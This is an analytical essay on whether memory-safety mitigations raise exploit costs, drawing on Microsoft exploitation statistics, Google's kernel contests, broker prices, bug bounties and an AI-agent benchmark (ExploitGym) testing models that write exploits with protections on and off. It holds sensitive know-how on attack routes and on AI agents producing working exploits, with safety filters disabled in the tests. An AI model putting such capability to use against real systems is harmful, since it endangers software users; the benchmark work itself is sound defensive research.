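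The fall in the share makes the change look bigger than it was. Microsoft patched almost twice as many flaws in 2015 as in 2010, and many of the extra ones had probably never interested an attacker. If it had patched only 218, as in 2010, the 18 exploited flaws would have made up 8%. The 2015 count was also only a quarter lower than in 2006, before Vista, when attackers exploited 24 flaws. The peak came three years after Microsoft had shipped both DEP and ASLR, when many people were still running Windows XP. The fall therefore fits the spread of protected machines better than the release dates of the protections.

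Observed exploitation fell even as the number of memory errors grew, so a shortage of errors can't explain the decline. Microsoft (2019) reported that about 70% of the flaws it catalogued each year were still memory-safety errors, while the total number of flaws kept rising.

A second set of figures, from Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited*, helps to show why. It covers only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and sorts them by when the first known exploit appeared. The 2010 figure for zero-days is derived by subtracting the others.

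| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch (zero-day) | 17 | 13 | −24% |
| Up to 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 | −86% |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 | −91% |
| Total | 70 | 20 | −71% |

Of the 50 exploits that disappeared, 46 were for flaws that already had a patch. Mitigations alone are unlikely to explain this, because DEP and ASLR hamper zero-day exploits as much as any others. Timing probably explains the difference. Windows Update was reaching more machines sooner while mitigations were making exploits slower to write, and an exploit that takes six weeks to write is little use against people who have all patched within four. Zero-day exploits don't face that deadline. The figures can't show how much each cause contributed, and it may be a mistake to try to separate them, since patching and mitigations each made the other more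 effective.

This is also the part of the gain that AI threatens most, because AI shortens the time needed to write an exploit but does not by itself make anyone install a patch sooner. In 2019 BornCity concluded from Miller's figures that administrators could put off Microsoft's updates for up to 30 days without much extra risk. That advice was defensible while few attackers bothered to turn patches into exploits, but it is poor now that a downloadable model can do so for about $1,000, as Ament and colleagues found with Firefox.

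The people using exploits also changed. Microsoft studied 16 remote code execution flaws that attackers were known to have used between January 2012 and February 2014. Attackers first used nine of them against specific victims, and criminals tried the same exploits on the general public only months after the patch. By 2018 the shift to targeted attacks was nearly complete, at least for zero-days. MacSurfer's *Microsoft* reports Miller's finding that 90% of that year's zero-days in Microsoft products turned up in targeted attacks. The other 10% were used by people experimenting with demonstration code, and none were used in ordinary crime.

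### Other explanations for the fall

Miller noted that worms such as Nimda and Sasser, which spread by themselves across the internet in the early 2000s, were no longer a regular occurrence, and credited several measures including DEP and ASLR. Another of those measures was the Windows XP firewall, which Microsoft switched on by default in the same service pack that introduced DEP. A firewall stops a worm from reaching the flawed program, so the decline in worms doesn't show how much DEP contributed.

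Browsers also blocked or removed a lot of code. Internet Explorer began blocking outdated versions of Java in August 2014. Its successor, Edge, launched in 2015 without toolbars, ActiveX plug-ins or the old scripting engines. Attackers can't exploit a plug-in that the browser doesn't run, however cheap labour becomes.

Better detection could raise or lower the count of known exploits. If defenders catch a larger share of attacks, the count should rise, so a fall would be more impressive. But attackers who expect to be caught have a reason to use an exploit against only a few chosen victims, which makes it harder to notice.

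The last problem, that the count includes only exploits defenders notice, is the most serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers use 40 exploits on the general public and defenders notice 90% of them, for a count of 36. If the attackers then switch to a few selected victims and defenders notice only a quarter, the count drops to 10, although the attackers still have all 40 exploits. That 72% fall is about the size of the one Microsoft measured. In *Known unknowns*, Gaynor warned against building security on the assumption that defenders will know when attackers are exploiting a flaw.

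Hidden exploits probably don't explain the whole decline. Mass attacks are hard to miss, and they did become rare, which spared many people. Attackers also became more cautious, plausibly because exploits had become more expensive to replace. But the figures can't show that the total number of working exploits fell by 70%.

### Google's kernel contests

Attack records also leave out the attacks people gave up on, because nobody sees them. Contests come a little closer to capturing these attempts, because the organiser controls the target. In 2020 Google started a contest called kCTF, which invited researchers to attack a test copy of its cloud platform, break out of a container (a compartment that separates one customer's program from the rest of the machine) and steal a secret string called a flag. Entries increased after Google raised the rewards. Vela (2022), in *Roses are red, Violets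 are blue Giving leets more sweets*, counted nine entries in three months, at least five of them using zero-days.

Every flag that researchers had captured from Google's targets by August 2022 came through a flaw in the Linux kernel. Google then added new targets, including a kernel with experimental mitigations against four common ways of abusing the heap, the memory the kernel allocates and frees as it runs. In *Making Linux Kernel Exploit Cooking Harder*, Vela (2022) expected these mitigations to hinder 10 out of 13 exploits submitted over the previous year and to make 9 out of 10 submitted flaws harder to exploit.

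Researchers still beat the hardened kernel. In a review published after the first 42 exploit submissions, Google reported that every exploit that did so used a flaw in io_uring, a fairly new part of Linux that lets programs send the kernel batches of reads and writes. Google didn't report how many of these exploits there were. Flaws in io_uring also accounted for 60% of all entries in the preceding year. Google explained that io_uring still had severe flaws and gave attackers strong primitives. An attacker with a strong enough primitive may not need the techniques that a mitigation blocks.

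Google decided to limit io_uring in its own products and to treat it as safe only for trusted components. The winning entries against the hardened kernel got past four purpose-built mitigations, but none would have worked as submitted if the attacker couldn't reach io_uring. Programs that relied on io_uring would have had slower input and output without it.

Entrants found other routes. Google's rules for the successor contest, kernelCTF, disable io_uring on the main target and, from kernel version 6.6, also disable nftables, a part of the kernel's firewall that researchers had presumably moved on to. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a later entry that beat the hardened kernel's protections through packet sockets, a networking feature, using a flaw that had been in Linux since 2005. This is displacement, but each move may also have made the researchers' work harder. They began with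 a young component known for its flaws and ended up with a bug that everybody had overlooked for twenty years.

The contest results can't be used to calculate a failure rate. On the main target, Google rewards only the first entry for each kernel version, so it doesn't count how many others could have succeeded, and it has no record of researchers who tried and gave up. The hardened target provides better evidence about mitigations. Google keeps it on an old kernel version so that entrants can start from an already public flaw, and accepts only exploits that clearly bypass one of the protections. The exploits must also work in at least 70% of runs, because one protection relies on chance and an attacker could otherwise beat it by luck.

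Some protections unintentionally helped attackers. On a security mailing list, the kernel developer Alexander Popov reported that two memory protections stopped simple attacks on use-after-free flaws but made a more elaborate attack completely reliable (Openwall, 2025). The protections sort objects into separate pools, which seems to have removed the random clutter that had hindered attackers. Another participant agreed that such sorting does more harm than good unless another protection stops memory from one pool being reused in another. *Prevent cross-cache attacks in the SLUB allocator* (Rizzo, 2023) had proposed that protection for the standard kernel two years earlier. It slowed a standard test, compiling the kernel, by 1–2%, and by more on machines with many processor cores. In 2025, Popov still described the kernel as wide open without it.

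In *Take a Deep Step into Linux Kernel Hardening Effectiveness*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared 121 public exploits since 2015 with 51 kernel defences. They rated 20 of the defences relatively secure and 31 bypassable or obsolete. Of the 64 methods of attack they identified, 23 met no defence. Their sample consists of exploits that worked, so it is bound to make defences look weak. Bypassing a defence may still have taken attackers weeks of effort each time. But AI greatly reduces that effort, so the 20 relatively secure defences are probably a better guide than all 51 to how much protection the kernel will keep.

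### MiraclePtr and the V8 sandbox

Chrome's developers measured two of their newer protections more carefully than most. One of them, MiraclePtr, deals with use-after-free errors. It keeps a hidden count of the pointers to each piece of memory. If Chrome frees a piece while the count is above zero, MiraclePtr sets that piece aside and fills it with a fixed pattern. An attacker then can't put new data where the stale pointer leads, and using that pointer usually just crashes the browser.

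Only pointers that the developers have converted to the new type get this protection. They converted more than 15,000 pointers before switching MiraclePtr on in 2022, and predicted that it would protect against about half of use-after-free bugs. Google (2024) checked the prediction against 168 reports of such bugs outside the confined page process, and found that MiraclePtr neutralised 57%. Of the neutralised bugs, 39 were covered because the developers had extended MiraclePtr to one more kind of pointer. Without that extension the share would have been about a third, which shows how much a protection's value can depend on widening its coverage.

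With the protection, Chrome's main process uses 5.5–8% more memory on desktop computers and about 2% more on Android, though the increase across all of Chrome's processes is 1–3%. Google found a few small slowdowns, such as tabs taking 1.5% longer to open on Android, and doesn't expect users to notice them.

The 57% figure is Google engineers' judgement about reported bugs, not a count of failed attacks. Google backed that judgement by lowering the severity rating of any bug that MiraclePtr covers. According to SecurityWeek (2026), Google also still offers one of its largest bonuses for bypassing MiraclePtr, which would make little sense if bypasses were common.

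MiraclePtr also helped find bugs. Its crashes are easy to recognise, and by investigating them Google discovered five of the six critical flaws it identified in the standard version of Chrome in 2023. In an earlier case, Google fixed a flaw it had found this way in Chrome 105. The fix protected Chrome's users, but some months later Google's analysts found attackers exploiting the same flaw against users of another browser built on Chrome's code, whose makers hadn't yet shipped the fix.

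The V8 sandbox addresses memory corruption in V8, which MiraclePtr doesn't. According to the V8 team, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the confined page process, and 60% began in V8. The usual remedies don't work well there. If one of V8's compilers wrongly removes a safety check as unnecessary, the machine code it produces from a page's JavaScript can corrupt memory even if the compiler itself is written in Rust. About half of the bugs found and exploited in V8 were in its compilers. The team considered removing the compilers and using a memory-safe language for the rest of V8, but this would have made demanding pages 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

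V8's developers assume that attackers will corrupt its memory, and they designed the V8 sandbox to stop the damage from spreading. According to Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* page, the design assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox and read memory outside it. The protection therefore doesn't depend on a secret that might leak, which makes it a hard barrier in design. It slows typical workloads by about 1% or less. A typical attack on Chrome now needs a bug in V8, another in the V8 sandbox and a third in Chrome's outer sandbox, according to OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024).

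The key question, according to the OffensiveCon talk, is whether the extra bug is hard to find. Chrome had shipped the sandbox by default for about two years before its developers thought it good enough, in 2024, to pay researchers for breaking it, and even then they compared it to a beta release. Attackers were already getting past it in that period. Encouragingly, nearly all the holes discovered by then were simple errors, such as a missing length check, which ordinary tools can find and ordinary protections can block. The team was replacing a boundary that nobody knew how to defend with one that defenders could gradually repair. No published count shows how many real attacks the sandbox has stopped, but researchers have since tested AI agents against it.

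### Higher costs or different targets?

Internet Explorer provides good evidence for both readings. Attackers used eight zero-days against it in 2013, four in 2014 and one in 2015, while the number of days on which a known zero-day attack was under way fell from 135 to 45 to 6. Microsoft had hardened the browser against use-after-free bugs in the summer of 2014 and added Control Flow Guard that winter, so the timing fits the view that mitigations worked. But the Black Hat talk also includes a timeline of more than two dozen flaws that attackers exploited between early 2014 and mid-2016, and most of them were in Adobe's Flash player, which ran inside the same browsers. Attackers could still break into Windows computers through web pages by exploiting Flash, until Microsoft put Flash in its own sandbox and browser makers eventually dropped it.

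Attackers also moved to different kinds of flaw. According to PortSwigger, Miller said in a 2019 talk that old-fashioned buffer overruns had become less useful to attackers, and that use-after-free and heap errors made up a larger share of what they exploited. This was the predictable result of stack protections such as canaries. MiraclePtr may well have the same effect on use-after-free errors in Chrome.

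Attackers also had more success against older software. TechRadar's *Zero-day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest version* reports Miller's finding that only 38% of the Windows zero-days that became known between 2015 and 2019 worked on the newest version of Windows at the time. Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version* adds that mitigations were responsible in about 66% of incidents. That can't be a share of all the zero-days, because only 62% failed. If it is a share of the failures, mitigations stopped about 41% of the zero-days, and the remaining 21% or so failed for other reasons, perhaps because the newest version no longer contained the flaw.

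Even 41% probably overstates how well mitigations would work against a determined attacker. Exploit writers target the systems their victims use, and many victims were running old versions of Windows. An exploit may have failed on the newest version because its writer had no reason to make it work there. Still, skipping the newest version saved the writer some effort, so that version took more work to attack.

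Displacing attackers is hard to separate from making their work harder, since attackers usually move because their current approach has become more difficult. The move helps victims only if the alternative is worse for the attacker. Moving from Internet Explorer to Flash barely inconvenienced exploit sellers. Sandboxes added lasting work because attackers needed a second or third flaw to escape them, and that requirement has so far remained through every change in technique since 2008.

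The biggest shift was away from exploits. Miller said that criminals had come to rely more on phishing, fake technical support and documents that trick people into running hidden commands. These methods need no memory error, so mitigations didn't stop them and protected the criminals' victims less than Microsoft's figures suggest. These criminals may still be able to use exploits. Many of them probably switched because deception was cheaper, and that comparison changes if a working exploit costs a few thousand dollars in computing. AI also makes deception cheaper, so they may not all return to exploits, but the low exploitation rates of the 2010s partly reflect a price difference that mitigations alone can't preserve.

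## What exploit prices show

If mitigations make exploits harder to build, exploits should become more expensive. Some prices are public. Brokers advertise what they will pay for exploits to resell to governments and other clients, and software makers offer bounties for flaws to fix. People in the trade often treat these figures as a measure of security. In September 2019, the broker Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones for the first time. It said that full Android chains had become "very hard and time consuming" to develop, Security Affairs reported.

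Exploit prices give some evidence of what exploits cost to make. Sellers can't stay in business by selling below cost, so a price that buyers regularly pay puts a ceiling on the cost. But nearly all the public figures are offers rather than sale prices. An exploit may cost more to build than the offer if nobody accepts it, or far less if many people do. Brokers don't publish how many sellers they have, so outsiders can't tell which is the case.

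Demand can also change offers on its own. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, cited high demand when it raised its offers for Android and iPhone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, though phones had not become 100 times harder to break into.

Brokers also pay for secrecy, since a patch would stop the exploit from working. Google concedes in its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* that brokers may pay more than it does, and warns that their clients may use the exploits against activists and dissidents. Some researchers refuse to sell on those terms, and others may fear legal trouble, so brokers probably have to pay extra to find willing sellers.

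Google has priced some of these qualities separately in its kernelCTF contest. It listed a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit against the main target, plus $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs and $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day. Google was therefore willing to pay almost as much for the flaw's novelty as for the exploit.

### RAND's study of zero-days

The best evidence on exploits before AI comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, in which Ablon and Bogart examined a private stock of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the flaws went undetected for 6.9 years on average, and the public still didn't know about 40% of them. Once someone had found a flaw, writing a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days.

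At the $5,000 a week assumed in the earlier cost example, 22 days of one person's work costs about $16,000, excluding the search for the flaw. That is far less than the millions that brokers advertise. RAND explained that the buyer often sets the price, regardless of how long the work took, according to passages from its study copied in blkstone (2017), *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*. One research firm told RAND that it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list, so the list wasn't a reliable guide to actual sale prices.

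The lifetimes help to explain why exploits were worth so much more than the labour in them, since a buyer could expect years of use from a single purchase. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years, a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, and no characteristic of a flaw indicated how long it would last. This is close to what would happen if every flaw had about a 13% chance of exposure each year, regardless of its age.

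Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit is worth $500,000 a year to its buyer. Over an average life of 6.9 years, it is worth about $3.5 million. If AI-driven bug hunting cuts the average life to one year, the exploit is worth only $500,000, even though it is no easier to build. A fall in exploit prices could therefore be bad for users, if it means that AI has made exploits easier to write, or good for them, if it means that defenders have become much better at finding the flaws.

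People who sell exploits already worry that exploits will stay usable for less time. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses "half-day" for a flaw that is still secret but probably won't be for long, because AI models are heavily searching the software that contains it. The essay, published by Margin Research, a firm that works in this market, predicts volatile prices, with sudden gluts and shortages. Customers may find that a rival has bought the same exploit, or decide that an AI model makes buying unnecessary. But customers who need constant access also have to replace exploits more often, which would increase demand.

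The lifetimes of software flaws had probably not fallen sharply before AI. A later RAND report found that flaws in IT infrastructure lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software. This average is less than half of 6.9 years, but the later data came from a public catalogue, which tends to show shorter lifetimes because it leaves out flaws that are still secret.

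### Broker offers for phones and browsers

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, an analysis of attacks on firewalls and similar equipment, collects the price lists that were public in early 2026. The table compares Zerodium's last list with the 2024 list from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates. All the figures are offers. A "zero-click" attack works without the victim doing anything.

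| Target | Zerodium's last list | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome, full chain | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |

The two brokers have different clients and define their categories differently, so time alone doesn't explain the price gaps in the table. But Crowdfense's own offers rose similarly. Its top offer was $3 million in 2019 and $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The 2024 offer was for a zero-click attack that arrives by text message.

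Phones and browsers gained many protections in those years, and the offers are what one would expect if the protections worked. But governments also had good reasons to want access to phones, which would have raised the offers anyway. Demand also complicates comparisons within one list. Crowdfense offers five times as much for a desktop Chrome chain as for a Firefox chain, which may mean that Firefox is easier to attack or only that fewer people use it.

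The offers for network equipment are better evidence that difficulty matters. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, at most a fiftieth of what it offers for an iPhone exploit chain. TrendAI thinks these exploits are underpriced, because a firewall can give an attacker access to a whole organisation and attackers have used one exploit against hundreds of victims. Weak demand is therefore an unlikely reason for the low offers. More plausibly, these devices are easier to break into, so brokers have plenty of sellers to choose from.

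TrendAI also runs Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers pass the winning flaws to the software's maker. It estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times the contest's prizes for phone exploit chains, but only two to five times for home router exploits. It attributes the premium to secrecy. If that is right, most of the advertised price of a phone exploit reflects secrecy rather than the work of getting past the phone's mitigations.

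No broker appears to have published new prices since April 2026. The newest public list is Crowdfense's from 2024, which predates the AI models that can write exploits for hardened software. Broker prices therefore provide no evidence about how those models have affected the market.

### Bounties from Apple and Google

Software makers have kept publishing their rewards. In 2012 Google offered $60,000 for a full Chrome exploit (Chromium Blog, 2012). Google reasoned that it learned more from complete exploits than from isolated bugs and could use them to improve its mitigations and sandbox. By 2025 the top Chrome reward had risen to $250,000, well ahead of inflation. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Apple's October 2025 announcement, which doubled the top award to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware. Bonuses, such as one for defeating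 the iPhone's optional Lockdown Mode, can bring the total to more than $5 million.

With every bonus included, Apple's award reaches the low end of Crowdfense's offers for a zero-click iPhone chain, but the basic $2 million is well below them. Apple may have raised its award because such chains had become harder to build or because it wanted to compete with brokers, and nothing in the announcement shows which.

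Google paid more than 700 researchers a record total of over $17 million in 2025, up more than 40% on 2024 (Google, 2026). At the end of April 2026, it changed its rewards for Chrome and Android in opposite directions.

Google changed Chrome's base reward for a memory-safety flaw to $500, with more for flaws that an attacker could easily reach or exploit. It also dropped the bonuses it had introduced the year before for reports that demonstrated control over memory or the ability to run code. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that researchers complained some rewards were now ten times smaller. Google still offered up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain and a bonus of up to $250,000 for bypassing MiraclePtr.

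Google raised its top Android award from $1 million to $1.5 million for a zero-click attack that compromises the Titan M, the security chip in Pixel phones, and survives a restart. The award for the same attack without surviving a restart rose from $500,000 to $750,000, and the award for stealing data from the phone's secure chip rose from $250,000 to $375,000. All three rose by half, which looks more like a policy decision than a fresh estimate of how hard each attack is. Google also became less interested in Linux kernel flaws outside its own components unless the researcher could prove they were exploitable on its devices.

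### Why did Google cut its Chrome rewards?

These changes may mean that AI made individual flaws cheap, while complete chains through strong mitigations stayed expensive. Google's explanation partly supports this reading. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that AI had made it much easier to explain a bug, suggest a fix and find variants of known problems. Google also said that it kept changing its products to make full chains increasingly difficult. It steered Android researchers towards kinds of flaw that AI tools have trouble finding.

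Google may instead have been trying to manage a flood of reports. It asked researchers to replace long write-ups, which AI produces effortlessly, with short reports that include proof of the bug. It expected its total payments to rise in 2026 even as many individual rewards fell, so it evidently expected to pay for many more reports. The problem went beyond Chrome. The Internet Bug Bounty, a separate programme, had already stopped taking submissions because of the volume. In October Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about its open-source products because so many of the automated ones were invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

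A third explanation is that Google needs outsiders less. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini model to automatically find, sort and patch Chrome flaws. An outside report is worth little to Google if its own tools would have found the same bug a week later. Researchers also bear the risk of duplicating someone else's work, because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays nobody if its internal fuzzers find the flaw within 48 hours of the report. If half of a researcher's reports are duplicates, their expected reward per report is half the listed amount.

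Google then raised its Chrome rewards again on 13 October, a change that *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a partial reversal. The base reward quadrupled to $2,000. A flaw that lets an attacker write chosen data to memory in one of Chrome's more powerful processes can now earn up to $20,000, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for researchers who build new fuzzers.

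The reversal is hard to explain if rewards track how difficult flaws are to find. AI models had improved since April, which presumably made flaws easier to find, yet Google paid more for them. The increase makes more sense if the April cuts had reduced useful reports along with useless ones. The new amounts fit that explanation, since the largest go to researchers who demonstrate what an attacker could do with a flaw, which is hard to fake with a long write-up.

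Still, individual flaws seem to have lost value. In 2025 a researcher earned $250,000 for one flaw that let code escape Chrome's sandbox, as SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports. The 2026 maximum for a controlled write is far lower, at $20,000, though the categories don't match exactly. Report volume and Google's own bug hunting may account for much of the difference. The rewards alone can't show how much of it comes from cheaper discovery by outsiders.

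### Did complete chains stay expensive?

Building a full chain became cheaper, although Google's price for one did not fall. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a three-flaw Chrome chain that the security firm XBOW built in August 2026 with AI agents running a publicly available OpenAI model. It earned the first $250,000 full-chain reward under the April rules. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that such a chain used to take four people six to nine months. XBOW built its chain in six days and spent about $40,000 on AI charges.

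At $5,000 per person per week, four people working for six to nine months would cost roughly $520,000 to $780,000. Six days of one researcher's time and the AI charges come to about $45,000. On these figures, Google's reward would once have covered less than half the cost of a chain and now covers more than five times the cost. Because the reward stayed the same, the price alone would not have shown this drop in cost.

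The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage. XBOW, which sells AI-driven security testing, estimated the old cost itself. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) notes that the six days followed months of preparation, and that XBOW's first full chain took two months. People also chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to combine. But XBOW can presumably reuse much of the preparation, so its next chain may cost closer to $45,000 than to the full startup cost.

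A second team's work was slower and perhaps more typical. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that took three months of part-time work in 2026, most of it done by AI, and earned $117,000 in rewards.

Both teams still needed several flaws, so Chrome's barriers were working. The barriers also made the attackers depend on every flaw staying secret. One version of XBOW's chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the bugs, and the team recovered only because it had prepared spares. An attacker who wants to use a chain for months faces that risk every day, and would need more spares than a team that has to win a reward once.

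Google also pays far more for a full chain than for its parts. Under the October rules, a memory write in the process that displays pages earns up to $8,000, a V8 sandbox flaw $5,000 and a controlled write in a more powerful process up to $20,000. These total at most $33,000, while a working chain made from roughly those parts earns $250,000. Google may be paying for the difficulty of combining them, or for what it learns from a complete attack. *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google introduced an award of the same size in November for a very different task, taking full administrative control in its cloud.

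While the reward stays fixed, the number of teams that collect it is more informative than the amount. If many teams claim $250,000 for Chrome chains over the next year, the cost of building one has fallen for skilled researchers generally, not just for XBOW. A low number would be harder to interpret, because a team with a working chain could keep it secret and sell it to Crowdfense, whose list price is six times the reward.

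## Controlled tests of AI agents with protections on and off

The price of an exploit depends on secrecy and demand as well as difficulty. A laboratory test can measure difficulty more directly by giving an AI agent the same flaws twice, first with the protections off and then with them on. The survival rate is the share of flaws exploited with the protections off that the agent can still exploit with them on. The lower the rate, the more effective the protections are against that agent.

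### The ExploitGym experiment

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison in May 2026 with ExploitGym, which contains 898 real vulnerabilities that already have patches. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent must turn the flaw into an attack that runs unauthorized code.

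The researchers put a freshly generated secret where only such an attack can reach it, and give the agent two hours to retrieve it. Another AI agent then reads the record of each attempt and rejects those that used a flaw other than the one the attacker received. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved it 210 times and used the intended flaw in 120. In the rejected attempts, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first one. A real attacker can use any flaw, so the official scores understate what these agents could do.

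In the first round, Wang and colleagues switched off the protections and the filters that AI companies use to block misuse. They then repeated every successful task with the protections on. Ordinary programs got address randomisation and stack canaries, and V8 got address randomisation and the V8 sandbox. The kernel got KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces, a feature that lets ordinary users reach parts of the kernel they otherwise couldn't.

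The table gives the number of successes with protections off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All targets | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

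Wang and colleagues also report totals of 37 successes on ordinary programs, 20 on V8 and 12 on the kernel in the round with protections on. These combine all the agents' successes, so a target that two agents broke counts twice.

The protections stopped most of each model's exploits. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the centre that led the project, concludes that defences help but don't fully stop AI-driven attacks. The protections also widened the gap between the models. Mythos Preview produced 31% more exploits than GPT-5.5 without protections and more than twice as many with them. Sceptics had argued that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's abilities, according to a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks. But a benchmark that leaves the protections off can make two models look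 closer than they would be against a protected system.

The samples are small, so Mythos Preview's true survival rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 36%, and GPT-5.5's from 12% to 25%. The difference between them is still probably real. The weaker models' 38 straight failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Those models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the downloadable model that later turned published Firefox fixes into exploits. Some of them also performed below their ability in the first round. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often gave up after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, and GLM-5.1 refused 23 tasks on safety grounds.

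### What the protections added to the cost

These results allow a rough estimate of how much protections raise an attacker's costs. GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, or some $31,000 for all 898. It produced 120 working exploits, at about $260 each, including the cost of failed attempts. If it had attacked only protected targets, at the same cost per attempt, and had succeeded on the same 21, each exploit would have cost about $1,480, nearly six times as much.

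For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives about $420 without protections and $7,600 with them, an 18-fold increase. The two models' version dates are seven weeks apart, and over that time the cost fell by four fifths with protections and by less than two fifths without them. Unlike the tedious mitigation in the earlier example, these protections came to add less to the cost in relative as well as absolute terms.

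The dollar figures are approximate. Attempts against protected targets may take longer and cost more, which would raise the protected price. But the agents weren't tested on the protected versions of targets they had failed to break without protections, and they might have broken a few of those by luck. GPT-5.4's protected price is based on just three exploits, and one more would have lowered it to $5,700.

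### Why survival varied between targets

Mythos Preview's survival rate was 23% on ordinary programs, 25% on the kernel and 45% on V8. The V8 result is surprising because the V8 sandbox is meant to be a hard barrier.

The age of the targets is part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues built each V8 target from the version that contained the flaw, so its sandbox also had the holes present at the time. They report that agents escaped through holes that researchers had already documented. The 45% therefore applies best to an attack on somebody who hasn't updated their browser. An attacker with a zero-day for the latest Chrome would face a sandbox whose developers had had more time to close such holes. Some of the V8 tasks also began with a flaw in the sandbox, which gave the agent part of what it needed to escape.

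But GPT-5.5 was tested on the same old versions and kept only 3 of its 27 V8 exploits with the protections on, so a documented hole didn't help every agent equally. GPT-5.4 kept none. In one of its V8 successes with the protections off, it started with a bug that crashed only a special debugging build and did nothing harmful in the ordinary one. It used that bug to gain control of memory and then run its own code. With the protections on, it could no longer do so.

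On the kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview in both rounds. The samples are small enough that Mythos Preview's kernel survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%. Still, the results suggest that an agent doesn't have one general ability to get past protections. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is hard to exploit even without protections because other processes constantly rearrange its memory, many flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash provides little information about what went wrong.

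Unlike the other protections, the namespace restriction cuts off access to flawed code that an attacker can reach only through a user namespace. Google's limits on io_uring in its kernel contest worked in a similar way. Even a more capable agent would have to find another route to the code. The published results don't separate the effect of this restriction from that of KASLR, so they can't show how much each contributed to the kernel's protection.

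### What the survival rates leave out

Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the first-round successes with the protections still off as a control, so nobody knows how many the agents would have failed through bad luck. If, hypothetically, Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its 157 exploits, or about 126, the 45 that worked with protections on would give a survival rate of 36% instead of 29%.

The two-hour limit also makes the protections look stronger. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the unprotected tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. A protection that adds two hours of tedious work would therefore count as a complete success, even though it would barely hinder an attacker who had a couple of days. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours per unprotected task, it kept finding new exploits without levelling off. All the agents together had broken 190 targets in two hours, and the six-hour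 runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, so nearly all of the additional 49 presumably came from Mythos Preview. Some may have come from the second try rather than the extra time.

The test also helps the agents by letting them reset the target as often as they like, so a wrong guess loses them only a little time. Wang and colleagues note that agents got past address randomisation partly by repeated guessing, and that those exploits would be riskier in a real attack. The survival rate therefore leaves out most of what an attacker could expect to lose from being exposed.

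The targets also had fewer defences than many real systems. The programs ran without the shadow stacks and control-flow integrity that some products now use. The V8 targets were stand-alone copies of the engine, so the agents didn't have to escape from Chrome's outer sandbox. The benchmark has no Windows, iPhone or Android targets.

Many of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, which alone could explain a low overall score. The design handles this problem, which is common in such tests, well because the survival rate counts only flaws that the same agent has already exploited once. When an exploit fails in the second round, the protections are therefore a likely reason.

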